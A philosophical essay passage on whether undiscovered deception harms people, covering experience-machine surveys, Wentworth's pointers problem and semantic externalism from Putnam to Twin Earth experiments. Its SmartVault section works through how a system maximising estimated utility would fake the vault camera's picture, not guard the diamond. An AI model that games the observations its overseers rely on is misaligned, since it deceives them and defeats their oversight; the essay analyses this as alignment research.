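None of these surveys closely replicates another. Nozick's original machine and Weijers's 2018 machine are similar, but 84 per cent of respondents refused the first and only 58 per cent refused the second. The later version spared its users health problems, and the respondents were not students this time, so it's hard to say what caused the drop.

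When family and friends had all gone into experience machines of their own, the share of people willing to enter one rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Weijers takes this to mean that reality matters less to people than their family and friends do. But both versions of the machine supplied improved copies of everyone the user loved, and nobody inside could have told the copies from the originals. If people stayed out to keep their actual friends, they cared little about reality in general but a good deal about whether their friends were real, even though they could not have detected the difference from inside.

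In Hindriks and Douven's study, 53 per cent of people said they would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without replacing the world around them, while 29 per cent said they would enter the experience machine. This also suggests that people care about contact with the real world, though some of the difference may come from pills being more familiar than tanks.

### What is good for someone and what they want

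So far the question has been whether an undiscovered deception is bad for the person deceived. A separate question is whether that person wants not to be deceived. The obvious answer is yes, and this is consistent with the experience view.

Suppose a parent whose child is away on a long journey could choose between a safe child they falsely believe is hurt and a hurt child they falsely believe is safe. Most parents would readily choose the first, although it would make them miserable. A hedonist can agree that the second option is better for the parent, but the choice still makes sense because the parent's goal is the child's safety, not their own peace of mind. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most people value more in life than their own well-being.

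Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* gives an example in which a desire is fulfilled without seeming to benefit the person who has it. Suppose you meet a sick stranger and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he is later cured without your knowing. Parfit finds it implausible that his recovery makes your own life go better, so he rejects the theory that every fulfilled desire is good for the person who has it. He also describes a narrower theory, *Success Theory*, which counts only desires about your own life. If you strongly want other people not to deceive you and they do, this theory implies that you are worse off even if you never find out. *Preference-Hedonism* counts only desires about features of your life that you can discern by introspection, so it implies that the undiscovered deception leaves you no worse off. Both theories allow that your desire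 not to be deceived was unfulfilled.

This leaves a gap in Nagel's argument. The pain of discovering a betrayal may be reasonable simply because the person wanted loyal friends and has learned that he didn't have them. That doesn't show that their disloyalty was already bad for him. A mother who learns that her son has been ill for months is reasonably distressed, but nobody infers that his illness had been lowering her well-being all that time. Nagel can keep his first premise, but he needs to weaken the second to the claim that the suffering is reasonable if the betrayal was already something the person had reason to mind.

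This weaker conclusion applies to many hidden outcomes. If the hidden fact is that a child is in pain, even a strict hedonist who cares about everybody's experience will count it as bad, because the child feels the pain. The hedonist disagrees with most people only where the hidden fact changes nobody's experience, as when somebody replaces a diamond with a fake that no one will ever identify. Even then, the hedonist can say only that the owner is no worse off, and must accept that the owner wanted a diamond and doesn't have one.

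Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, planned an experiment on a case like this. A participant they call Alex will receive two economics books with either handwritten notes to him from the books' authors or fake notes. Alex prefers the real notes, but nobody could tell them apart from the fakes by looking. Other participants choose whether to give him the real notes or the fakes plus extra money, which increases in steps up to $50. They choose once for a case in which the experimenters tell Alex what he received and once for a case in which he never learns. The money comes out of Alex's bonus, so in the second case, a participant who picks the real notes makes him pay for something he can never confirm.

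Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* uses the same method of choosing for others. In it, 42 per cent of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what the person believes, 22 per cent treated it as a matter of belief alone, and 29 per cent gave weight to both belief and reality. So about seven in ten thought the facts mattered even when the person would never know them. Some of them may have been respecting Alex's wishes instead of judging what was good for him, and their choices alone can't show which. Either way, their choices, which involved real money, treated a preference about an undetectable fact as worth satisfying.

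Answers to more abstract questions are less reliable. Weijers found that people confidently say whether an event they never experience can make their lives better or worse, but often contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind their backs.

### When the harm began

When a deception comes to light, we can ask the deceived person when things went wrong. Suppose a woman learns in June that a close friend has been mocking her to others since January, and that the mockery has had no other effect on her. The harm began in January if the mockery was bad in itself, but in June if only experience counts, because until then her life felt the same as it would have if the friend had been loyal.

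Nagel allows a third answer, that the harm has no definite date. Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, but it makes no sense to ask when. Nagel thinks some misfortunes are similar, because they are relations between a person and circumstances elsewhere. This answer also counts against the experience view, since an unpleasant experience always happens at some time.

No survey seems to have asked people this question, so what follows relies on how they ordinarily talk. Someone in the woman's position might well say that the friendship had been a sham since January. But she may mean only that the lie began then, not that the harm did. A lie begins when someone tells it, on any view of well-being, so a survey would have to ask whether the months before June were worse for her, not just when the trouble began.

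Real frauds also make poor tests because they can affect people's experience before anyone discovers them. The parents in Tianshui would surely say their children's misfortune began with the lead in the food, not with the first honest blood test. A hedonist would agree, because lead harms a child's body whether or not anyone measures it. A case that separates hedonism from the opposing view has to leave everyone's experience unchanged until someone discovers the deception.

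Hindsight could distort the woman's answer even in a clean case. Once she knows about the mockery, she may remember pleasant evenings from the spring as humiliating ones. It would help to ask her both whether she was happy in the spring and whether her life was going well then. What she learned in June can't have changed how she felt in March, so if she now denies that she was happy, her memory has probably shifted. If she says that she was happy but that things were not going well for her, she is judging her life by more than her feelings, and her new knowledge has corrected her judgement of the facts.

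Asking somebody else earlier would also avoid hindsight. Another friend who finds out in March may feel sorry for the woman then, three months before she finds out herself. This friend may just be dreading that day, so a case in which she never finds out is clearer. If she dies without learning of it and the friend still pities her, the pity can't be about her distress. A hedonist may answer that the mockers wronged her without making her worse off, and the dating test doesn't show whether that is right. A parent who learns in June that a child fell ill in January also dates the bad event to January, though the misfortune was the child's. The answer "since January" shows what the person minded, but not whether it was part of their own well-being.

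People can also say what they want before anything has happened. Someone who writes a will gives instructions about events they will never observe, and Nagel lists an executor's ignoring those instructions among the injuries that wouldn't count as injuries under the experience view. The person making the will can't be imagining the pain of finding out, and no later discovery can affect their judgement. Yet people take care over their wills and choose executors they expect to carry them out.

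## Values as functions of things nobody observes

Someone who writes a will wants certain things to be true after they can no longer check. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) treats such wants as normal and argues that human values are mostly a function of latent variables, which people don't observe directly, such as whether a diamond is really in a vault. An AI that tries to serve those values has to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's head stand for. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

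### Utility and estimated utility

Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who represents the world with a causal model, a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. In the SmartVault, one variable records where the diamond is and another records whether anybody has tampered with the camera. Arrows run from both to a third variable, the picture on the screen, which is the only one of the three that the person observes. Most of what people deal with is also latent, or not directly observed. Their eyes receive light, and from it they infer trees, cars and other people.

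The person also has a *utility function* u, which assigns a number to every way the variables X could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The person picks the action a that maximises *expected utility*:

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here do(a) means the person carries out a, and E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The function u takes the true values of the variables. The person doesn't know these values, so they have to choose by the average, and they may never find out how good the outcome was. Wentworth imagines paying somebody to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would mind if they left your name off, but you might never learn that they had.

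Suppose the owner of the vault values a kept diamond at 100 and a lost one at 0, and is 99 per cent sure that the diamond is there when the camera shows it in place. The estimated utility when the camera shows the diamond is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the camera feed, the estimate is still 99 but the true utility is 0.

The owner expects to be wrong about one intact picture in a hundred, so an occasional error of this kind is tolerable. These errors become a problem when something uses the estimate to choose plans. Suppose a guarding plan keeps the diamond 95 per cent of the time and otherwise lets a thief escape in full view of the camera, while a faking plan always loses the diamond but shows an intact picture every time.

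| Plan | Average estimate from the picture | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.95 × 99 ≈ 94 | 95 |
| Fake the picture | 99 | 0 |

A system will fake the picture if it maximises the estimate, but will guard the diamond if it maximises utility. The owner's figure of 99 per cent was reasonable for pictures produced in the ordinary way, but it is far too high once a system chooses plans by the picture. An owner who realises this should lower the figure. However, the owner cannot detect the change from the picture itself, and the table assumes an owner who keeps using the old figure.

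An owner who understood the faking plan would reject it, because E[u(X) | do(fake)] is 0. Wentworth therefore considers asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. This might work for ideal reasoners with accurate models and unlimited computing power. Real people can't predict everything a complicated plan will do, and they may lack the concepts to understand some plans, as a premodern thinker might have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

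### The hidden genocide

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place. The person would prefer a world without it, but doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks the two about the same. If the AI happens to include a news photograph of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that people only object to genocides that reach the news.

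This AI doesn't point out the differences that matter to people because it hasn't yet learned which ones do, not because it is trying to deceive anyone. Nobody could look through a whole world to find them. In this case, a person could tell the AI that genocide is bad whether or not anybody reports it. But somebody has to think of each such difference before anyone can ask about it.

Ratings of observations can also be ambiguous about what the person values. The rating of 99 for an intact picture fits an owner who values a kept diamond at 100 and a hidden theft at 0, but it also fits an owner who only wants a nice picture and values both outcomes at 99. If both owners rate an empty pedestal 0, their ratings of these two pictures are identical. A suspicious picture would distinguish them, because an owner who wants the diamond and thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance it is there would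 rate the picture 50, while the other owner would still rate it 99. Such evidence isn't always available, and Lang and colleagues show that feedback can leave a person's values ambiguous even when the learner knows exactly what the person sees and believes.

### People one will never meet

Watching what people do has a different limitation. There may be people whose happiness none of your choices will noticeably affect. Wentworth points out that you can value their happiness anyway, but your choices can't show it. Suppose your utility is f(A) + g(B), where A is how your family is doing and B is how a stranger in Mumbai is doing. If nothing you do affects B, the average of g(B) is the same for every action, so the difference in expected utility between actions a and b is

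E[f(A) | do(a)] − E[f(A) | do(b)]

The function g has dropped out, so you would behave the same way whether you wished the stranger well, wished them harm or didn't care.

The same arithmetic explains how people can value things they have never thought about. Programmers can store an infinite list in a small memory by writing a rule that generates its entries and computing each entry only when they need it. Wentworth thinks people's models of the world work in a similar way. To choose between two options, you only have to think about the variables your choice would change, not about how good the whole world is.

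Even when people can affect something, their behaviour does not fully reveal how they value it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a known result about inferring a person's rewards from expert behaviour. The person behaves the same way if Φ(s) − βΦ(s′) is added to the reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and β is a number below 1 by which the person discounts the future. When the discounted rewards are summed over a long run of steps, the added terms cancel except for Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Many reward functions therefore fit the same behaviour, however much of it someone records.

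That result assumes a person who plans well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that the ambiguity gets much worse without any assumption about planning. An owner who locks the vault every night might be a good planner who wants to keep the diamond, or a perfectly bad planner who wants somebody to steal it. The second explanation sounds absurd, but it fits the behaviour, and a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule it out.

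Yet people often work out what others want. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who wrote a follow-up to Wentworth's post, infers that people start with helpful assumptions, which an AI might share. Hypothetical questions can also help, because you can say what you would do if you could help the stranger. But the theorems that derive a unique utility function from choices typically require rankings of far more options than anybody faces, and Demski notes that many of these options would be nonsensical.

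### The happiness of ghosts

Wentworth raises a difficulty for his own distinction. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely thinking that they are. If there are no ghosts, one of the inputs to u corresponds to nothing in the world, and it's unclear what the "true value" of that input could be.

He says that talking about values "actually being satisfied" in the real world is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The inputs to a person's values seem to be the real conditions of high-level things such as people and trees. They can't be complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. They also can't be the person's own estimates, because then a good enough fake would satisfy the person's values. But people may be wrong about which high-level things exist, so an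 AI that adopts a person's model of the world may make bad predictions. An AI with a better model may have no variable that the person's values apply to.

The vault example avoided this problem by assuming that "the diamond" in the owner's model matches a real object. Without that assumption, nobody could say that the true utility after the theft was 0. Wentworth makes the same point about the genocide, where the estimate can be wrong only if there is a real value to compare it with. The assumption seems safe in both cases, although why a speaker's word refers to a real thing is a question for theories of reference. Wentworth also expects some latent variables to match real patterns. For example, an alien with very different concepts could still notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

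The natural reply is that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to make them happy. Demski made the example harder by imagining someone whose whole morality, including their reasons for being honest and not murdering relatives, rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. The AI may still be able to handle this case, because the person's beliefs may already determine how they would change their mind on learning the truth, and the AI could follow that. So he added that the person doesn't trust their own reaction and would want time to think, and perhaps help from somebody wiser, before deciding what to value in a world without ghosts.

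One commenter doubted that real people's values would collapse if they stopped believing in ghosts, because most of their motives don't involve ghosts. They would still protect their families, for example. Another noted that someone who lights incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in or because they like incense. An AI that learned there were no ghosts would still have to decide which of these motives to serve. These replies make a total collapse of values look unlikely, but neither commenter explained what would count as satisfying the motives that really were about ghosts.

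### Depression and other useful variables

Demski gives depression as a more ordinary example than ghosts. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, the single-condition model needs five links, one from the condition to each symptom, while a model that links every pair of symptoms needs ten. The hidden condition is a convenient summary, and people who use it may come to care about it directly.

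Suppose an AI understands all the links between symptoms but has no variable for depression, and people ask it to get rid of depression. It would be a mistake for the AI either to convince them that depression is gone or to fall back on their cruder model. Wentworth favours looking for the best translation between the two models. Demski worries that there may not be a good one, and suggests that the AI use whatever model people believe tracks the things they care about. A person could reasonably trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own, even if they couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory.

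This is a better target than agreement with the person's own estimate, which the AI could achieve by fooling them. But it relies on people being right about whom to trust, and a system could fake its credentials as well as its results. Demski treats manipulation as a separate problem, along with the danger that an AI will make people want things that are easier to provide. He also asks what it would mean for people to evaluate their values more fully than their limited brains allow. Wentworth replied that people probably never evaluate their values at all and only compare options that differ in fairly simple ways. Helping them would then mean comparing options that differ in more complicated ways.

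A later review of Wentworth's post calls the question important but not very new. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already asked what a single agent should do with its utility function U when it replaces its old model of the world with a new one. He proposed a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, chosen to make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The agent would then score a new state s by U(φ(s)). But if the old model has states only for happy ghosts and sad ghosts, every state of a ghostless world must be mapped to one of these or a mixture of them, and close agreement between predictions doesn't guarantee that the mapping is sensible.

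The reviewer thinks the post's main omission is that people learn. A person could start with a loose model that leaves many details open, and treat each detailed theory of the world as a way of filling it in. Each theory would then map back to the loose model, where the person's values apply. This works for someone whose original concepts allow for a world without ghosts, since they can already have a view about that possibility. Someone whose concepts don't allow for it would still have no way to apply their values to such a world.

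### When a variable is sure to translate

Wentworth has since studied when one agent's latent variable must have a counterpart in another's model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything the two observables have in common, so that once you know it, learning one observable doesn't help you predict the other. Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if she could work out hers from either observable alone.

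Temperature meets these conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, you can work out the temperature from any large chunk, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict a distant one. Bob is free to use either observable itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each.

If the observables are what reaches the owner, a perfectly hidden theft doesn't meet the exact conditions, because neither observable reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which limits the average remaining uncertainty, but this may not help much with rare fakes. An owner who is 99 per cent sure that the diamond is there has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. A translation could therefore be very good on average and still fail in the cases where somebody has faked the picture.

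It's also unclear how far the mathematics extends to what people value most. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, complains that work on natural latents keeps returning to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and rarely covers friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a set of test concepts ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. A commenter wonders whether even chairs would pass, since they vary so much physically and may share little except that one person can sit on them. Wentworth's 2025 update, *The Plan*, suggests that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous starting point so far on the core problem, but adds that his main focus has moved elsewhere.

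## Whether the words in our values refer to the outside world

*Semantic externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and not only on what is in the speaker's head. Most philosophers of language accept this for words like "diamond". If "diamond" meant "whatever looks like a diamond to me", an owner who wanted to keep "the diamond" would lose nothing when it was swapped for a good enough fake. As Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what the speaker's word refers to. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer slightly exaggerated when she told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." The view also has some awkward consequences for people who live among fakes.

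### Water, gold and elms

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in the 1970s. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, so what is in a speaker's head does not settle what their words refer to.

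Putnam explained this by how people teach such words. Somebody points to the liquid in a glass and says "this is water", meaning this liquid and anything that is the same liquid. It may take centuries of investigation to find out which other samples are the same liquid. Similarly, people pointed to certain stones and called them diamonds long before chemists showed, in the 1790s, that diamonds are carbon. If Putnam is right, "diamond" applied to stones of that kind all along and never to glass, even when the buyer couldn't tell the difference.

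Saul Kripke reached similar conclusions about gold and tigers. Fool's gold looks like gold but isn't gold. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) describes an example in which people discover that the animals they call tigers have three legs and no stripes, which an optical illusion had hidden. Kripke thought these animals would still be tigers. This is rather like a faulty camera feed, since every observation of the animals is wrong but the word "tiger" still refers to them.

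Kripke also argued from ignorance and error against the older view that descriptions fix reference. In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, Devitt (2021) considers this Kripke's most powerful argument against that view. Many people know too little about Einstein to single him out, yet they refer to him when they use his name. On Kripke's account, someone names a thing and others pick up the name from earlier speakers, which links their use of it to the original thing.

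On Putnam's view, people can be wrong to apply a word even when the checks of their time can't reveal the mistake. He considered a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have told from gold, although modern tests can. Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. But some possible check would have revealed the difference, because the metal would have behaved differently from gold in some situations. For example, it might have separated into two metals when melted, and if Archimedes had watched, he would probably have begun to doubt that it was gold. Putnam also thought that some truths could never be verified, such as the existence of infinitely many binary stars, if there are that many.

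Most speakers rely on other people to tell samples apart. Putnam said he couldn't distinguish an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could distinguish them. He called this the *division of linguistic labour*. The SmartVault's owner may not know how to test a diamond, and can leave that to gemmologists.

Tyler Burge extended the argument to words that don't name natural kinds. In his example, a man with arthritis believes that it has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction, so his belief was about arthritis and was false. If he had lived with exactly the same inner history in a community that also used "arthritis" for such pains in the thigh, his belief would have been about a different condition and might have been true.

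"My daughter" refers to one person, so a perfect double who took her place would not become the speaker's daughter. This is easier to accept than Putnam's claim about water. Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, denies that everyday concepts of liquids and animals depend on the outside world in the way Putnam claims, but grants that concepts of individuals do. Experts and the community also matter, since a laboratory can establish whether a girl is somebody's biological child, and the community's usage determines whether "daughter" includes a stepdaughter.

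Safe things don't share a hidden structure as samples of water do, but Burge's argument still applies to the word "safe". An owner who thinks that "the diamond is safe" just means "no alarm has gone off" has misunderstood a common word and would probably accept correction. Putnam allowed that some words have a simple definition and no hidden structure behind them. A hunter is just someone who hunts, but a man who only looks like a hunter isn't one. So a word can refer to more than appearances even if the things it refers to share no hidden structure.

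### From what a word means to what a person wants

The argument from reference to value goes like this:

1. "Diamond" refers to a kind of stuff, not to a look.
2. The owner wants the diamond to be in the vault.
3. The owner gets what they want only if the diamond really is in the vault.
4. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect picture of it, the diamond isn't in the vault.
5. So the owner doesn't get what they want.

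Externalism supports the first premise, which is about meaning, but it can't establish the second, which is about wanting. A theory of reference can settle what "diamond" refers to when the owner says "I want to keep the diamond", but not whether those words capture what the owner cares about. Suppose a thirsty visitor from Earth asks for water on Twin Earth. If Putnam is right, there is no water there. But the visitor will happily drink a glass of XYZ, and may not mind on learning what it was, because the visitor wanted something to quench thirst. Similarly, someone who asks a jeweller for diamond earrings may only want earrings that sparkle.

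People can also want something more specific than their word refers to. Laboratory-grown diamonds have the same crystal structure as mined ones, so on Putnam's account they are diamonds. If a thief swaps a grandmother's diamond for a laboratory-grown one of the same cut, the vault still contains a diamond, but an owner who wanted that particular stone has lost it.

A well-known argument that water must be H₂O in every possible world has a similar gap. Haukioja points out that we may learn from a theory of reference that water is the same substance as a given sample, and from chemists that the sample is H₂O, but the argument also needs the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, which neither the theory nor the chemistry provides.

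The argument from reference to value needs a premise about what the person cares about, and the evidence for that premise has to come from the person. The evidence is often good for precious things. Putnam noted that most people want a gold wedding ring to be gold and not just look like gold, and buyers of expensive stones pay to have them tested. In the surveys on undiscovered deception, many people also gave weight to facts that the person concerned would never learn.

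The vault case also depends less on externalism than it may seem to. When the pedestal is empty and a photograph covers the lens, no plausible theory of meaning implies that the vault contains a diamond. Even if "diamond" just meant "very hard, clear, glittering stone", a photograph wouldn't be one, and neither would a glass replica, because glass is too soft. The theories disagree only about a stone with all the familiar properties of a diamond but a different underlying structure.

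### Descriptions, uses and two-dimensional meaning

Before the 1970s, nearly all theories of reference were descriptive. On these theories, a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions competent speakers associate with it, usually of how a thing looks and behaves. XYZ fits the usual description of water, so a descriptive theorist can say it is water.

Another possibility is that people classify some things mainly by what they use them for. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt, people estimated that tea was 91 per cent H₂O and salt water only 83 per cent, but they call only the salt water "water", so something besides chemical composition must affect how people use the word. Her critics reply that tea has its own name because people are interested in what was added to the water. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) repeated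 and extended Malt's work in Italy and found that chemists tie "water" more closely to H₂O than laypeople do. *Water is not H2O* questions whether everyday kinds match scientific ones at all.

Putnam's theory left some room for this. He thought structure usually matters most, but that what counts as important depends on people's interests. People might therefore sometimes call XYZ "water" if they were using it as water. He also discussed jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures but a similar texture. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would say there were two kinds of water.

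A use-based account seems plausible for "safe", and it may also fit what some people want when they want a diamond. These people would accept any substitute that did everything they wanted the diamond for. They wouldn't accept a picture of a diamond on a screen, because it can only reassure the person watching. Nobody can wear it, sell it as a diamond or cut glass with it.

Two-dimensional semantics, which David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have defended, gives a word like "diamond" two aspects of meaning. The first is what the word refers to if a given scenario turns out to be the actual world. If every stone that jewellers had ever handled turned out to consist of XYZ, "diamond" would refer to XYZ. The second is what the word refers to in imagined worlds, given what the actual world is like. Since our diamonds are carbon, an imagined world in which people mine XYZ stones contains no diamonds,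 however similar the stones look. *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* explains why one aspect might not be enough. Somebody can know that there is water in rivers without knowing that it is H₂O, so "water" and "H₂O" seem to differ in some part of their meaning.

Philosophers often describe the first aspect in terms of appearances, because people pick out samples by how they look and behave. But a fake doesn't count as a diamond even under this aspect, which works roughly like the description "the stuff that most of the stones we call diamonds consist of". A replica that a thief made last night doesn't consist of that stuff. The two aspects also help explain why an owner who learned that all diamonds had always been XYZ would probably still want to keep the stone, but might feel cheated on learning that only this one was.

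### What ordinary speakers say

Putnam assumed that ordinary speakers would agree with him about Twin Earth. To test this, Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about something on Twin Earth whose inner structure was different from that of gold, tigers or water. In half of the stories it had the same look and other obvious properties, and in the other half it lacked those too. People then chose one of three statements about whether it was a member of the kind. These are the results for the lookalikes:

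| Lookalike of | It is one | It is not one | In one sense it is, in another it is not truly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tigers | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |

The mixed answer was the most popular for all three kinds, and only a minority gave Putnam's answer. Tobia and colleagues take this as evidence that people apply two criteria, one based on observable properties and the other on deeper structure. However, between 15 and 25 per cent of people also chose the mixed answer for things that had neither the look nor the structure, such as an undrinkable liquid that looked nothing like water. They can't have been using a look-based sense of the word, so some people may just like an answer that sounds careful. Another 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For lookalikes, average agreement was 4.7 that the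 thing in a sense belonged to the kind and 4.4 that in a sense it didn't, both only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

In a third experiment, with 456 people, participants were more willing to count a lookalike as water, gold or a tiger when the story was about a town's rules than when it was about supplies for a university science department. The same pattern appeared when 193 graduate students, mostly from elite universities, judged whether genetically modified fish were salmon.

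Some later experiments favour Putnam more. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) put similar cases to 600 people, using three types of question, and did not find the pattern expected if such terms had two meanings. The results were consistent with underlying structure being the only criterion for belonging to a kind. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2022), Koch and Wiegmann first taught participants to distinguish what is true from what a speaker has good reason to believe. Participants then read a story in which a traveller from Earth points to a pond of XYZ and says there is water in it. About 85 per cent said this was false, and a similar story about salt gave much the same result. Koch and Wiegmann suspect that misunderstandings lowered the figures in earlier studies. But about a quarter of those who started the training failed it and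 never saw the story, so the rest may have been unusually careful readers.

Other results fall in between. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found in three experiments that people's judgements depended on both appearance and underlying nature, and varied by degree with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* found that the same individuals used both kinds of information, so the mixed results can't be explained by two groups of people who each use only one.

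People's answers are not always consistent either. In a 1996 experiment that Devitt and Porter review, a significant number of participants gave the same verdict on two conflicting statements about Tibby, that she is a cat although we were wrong about her being a mammal, and that she isn't a cat although she is a robot controlled from Mars. Devitt and Porter blame fantastical stories and unfamiliar words for such contradictions, including those in their own experiments. They also suspect that no single theory fits every word. *Two sorts of biological kind terms* (2024) supports this with evidence that appearance partly determined what people called "rice", which matters in daily life, but not what they called "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle", a plant of little practical interest. By that reasoning, appearance may also partly determine what people call a "diamond".

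All these experiments test what people would call a thing, but people could still object to getting it. Someone may agree that a perfect imitation of gold is gold "in a sense" and still want their money back.

### Diamonds inside a simulation

Externalism implies that if people have only ever known a fake, their words for it don't refer to the real thing. In 1981 Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. Its word "tree" is connected only to whatever in the computer produces the experience of a tree. So when the brain thinks "there is a tree", it isn't thinking about real trees, and its thought may be true. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about real vats either, and Putnam concluded that this thought is false.

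In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, David Chalmers argued that someone who has always lived in a simulation is not deceived about most everyday things. Tables exist in that person's world, though they are ultimately made of computation. If so, the person's word "diamond" refers to simulated diamonds, and a wish to keep a diamond comes true if the simulated diamond stays in the simulated vault. Externalism then implies that the person wanted exactly what an outsider would call a fake, even though it had seemed to explain why a fake wouldn't satisfy the wish.

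This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that reference alone will rule out every deception, but it is much less serious for the SmartVault. Chalmers treats someone who recently entered a simulation as a different case, because they learned their words outside it and so have many false beliefs about their present surroundings. The SmartVault's owner is in a similar position, because "diamond" got its meaning from real stones long before anyone taped a photograph over the camera. Even a lifelong resident of a simulation can be robbed. If a simulated thief takes the simulated diamond and leaves a picture, the resident has lost what "diamond" refers to in their language.

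Tampering that begins after a word has acquired its meaning might still change that meaning if it lasts long enough. The philosopher Gareth Evans described three phases a name can go through after someone secretly replaces the thing it refers to. At first the name still refers to the original. Later, when speakers have information from both the original and the replacement, it no longer clearly refers to either. It could eventually refer to the replacement, but only once almost everything people associate with the name comes from the replacement.

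Koch and Wiegmann tested this idea by extending their story by 40 years. In one version the travellers settle on Twin Earth and use the local liquid every day, and in the other they sleep the whole time. The water and salt experiments each had about 200 participants. The table shows the share who said the travellers' statement was true.

| What the travellers did | On arrival | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
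| Used the local "water" | 16% | 40% |
| Slept (water story) | 13% | 11% |
| Used the local "salt" | 19% | 53% |
| Slept (salt story) | 12% | 16% |

A theft last night doesn't change what the word "diamond" refers to, but if a whole community fails to notice a substitution for decades, what its members refer to may change. Judging by this experiment, people disagree about when such a change has happened.

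A change in what the word refers to wouldn't make up for the original loss, though. Evans also discussed two babies who are accidentally switched, so each grows up with the other's name. Years later, each name refers to the child who answers to it. The parents may love the child they raised as their own, but if they discover the switch, they will surely want to know what happened to the child they lost. "My daughter" could now refer to either girl, and the parents can't use a theory of reference to decide how much each girl should matter to them.

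Words for feelings raise a further difficulty. Kripke pointed out that anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, whereas something can seem to be water without being water. Suppose a parent has always lived in a simulation, and the figure they call "my daughter" is a program that feels nothing. The parent's words may well refer to that program. But the parent also wants the daughter to be happy, and a program that feels nothing isn't happy.

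### Whether "good" works like "water"

People also describe what they want in words like "good" and "harm". Richard Boyd and some other moral realists have suggested that "good" works much like "water" and refers to whatever property has guided people's use of the word over time. If so, people could discover what goodness is by investigating it, as chemists discovered what water is.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered this in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called *Moral Twin Earth*. The people there use "good" and "right" as we do, to weigh what to do and to judge one another, and they are usually inclined to do what they call right. But different properties guide their use of the words. In the thought experiment, people's use on Earth follows a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth it follows a theory based on duties. An Earthling might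 say that breaking a particular promise is right because it will prevent more suffering, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth might say it is wrong.

If "right" worked like "water", the two would just be talking about different things, and they could stop arguing once they realised it. Horgan and Timmons find this implausible and think the two really do disagree about what is right. If so, local samples don't fix what "good" refers to the way they do for "water", and it is less clear that there could be experts on goodness whom everyone else could rely on as they rely on chemists.

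Janice Dowell objects that competence in our own language gives us no special insight into the words of an imaginary people, so our reaction to the story is weak evidence. Another possible reply to the argument is that the two speakers can disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different properties.

Even if Horgan and Timmons are right, an outcome can look good without being good. The lead in the kindergarten food at Tianshui harmed the children before any hospital reported it honestly. Anyone who thinks poisoning a child is harmful can see this without a theory of what "harm" refers to. People on the two planets could disagree about why poisoning is wrong and still agree that it matters whether the food contains lead.

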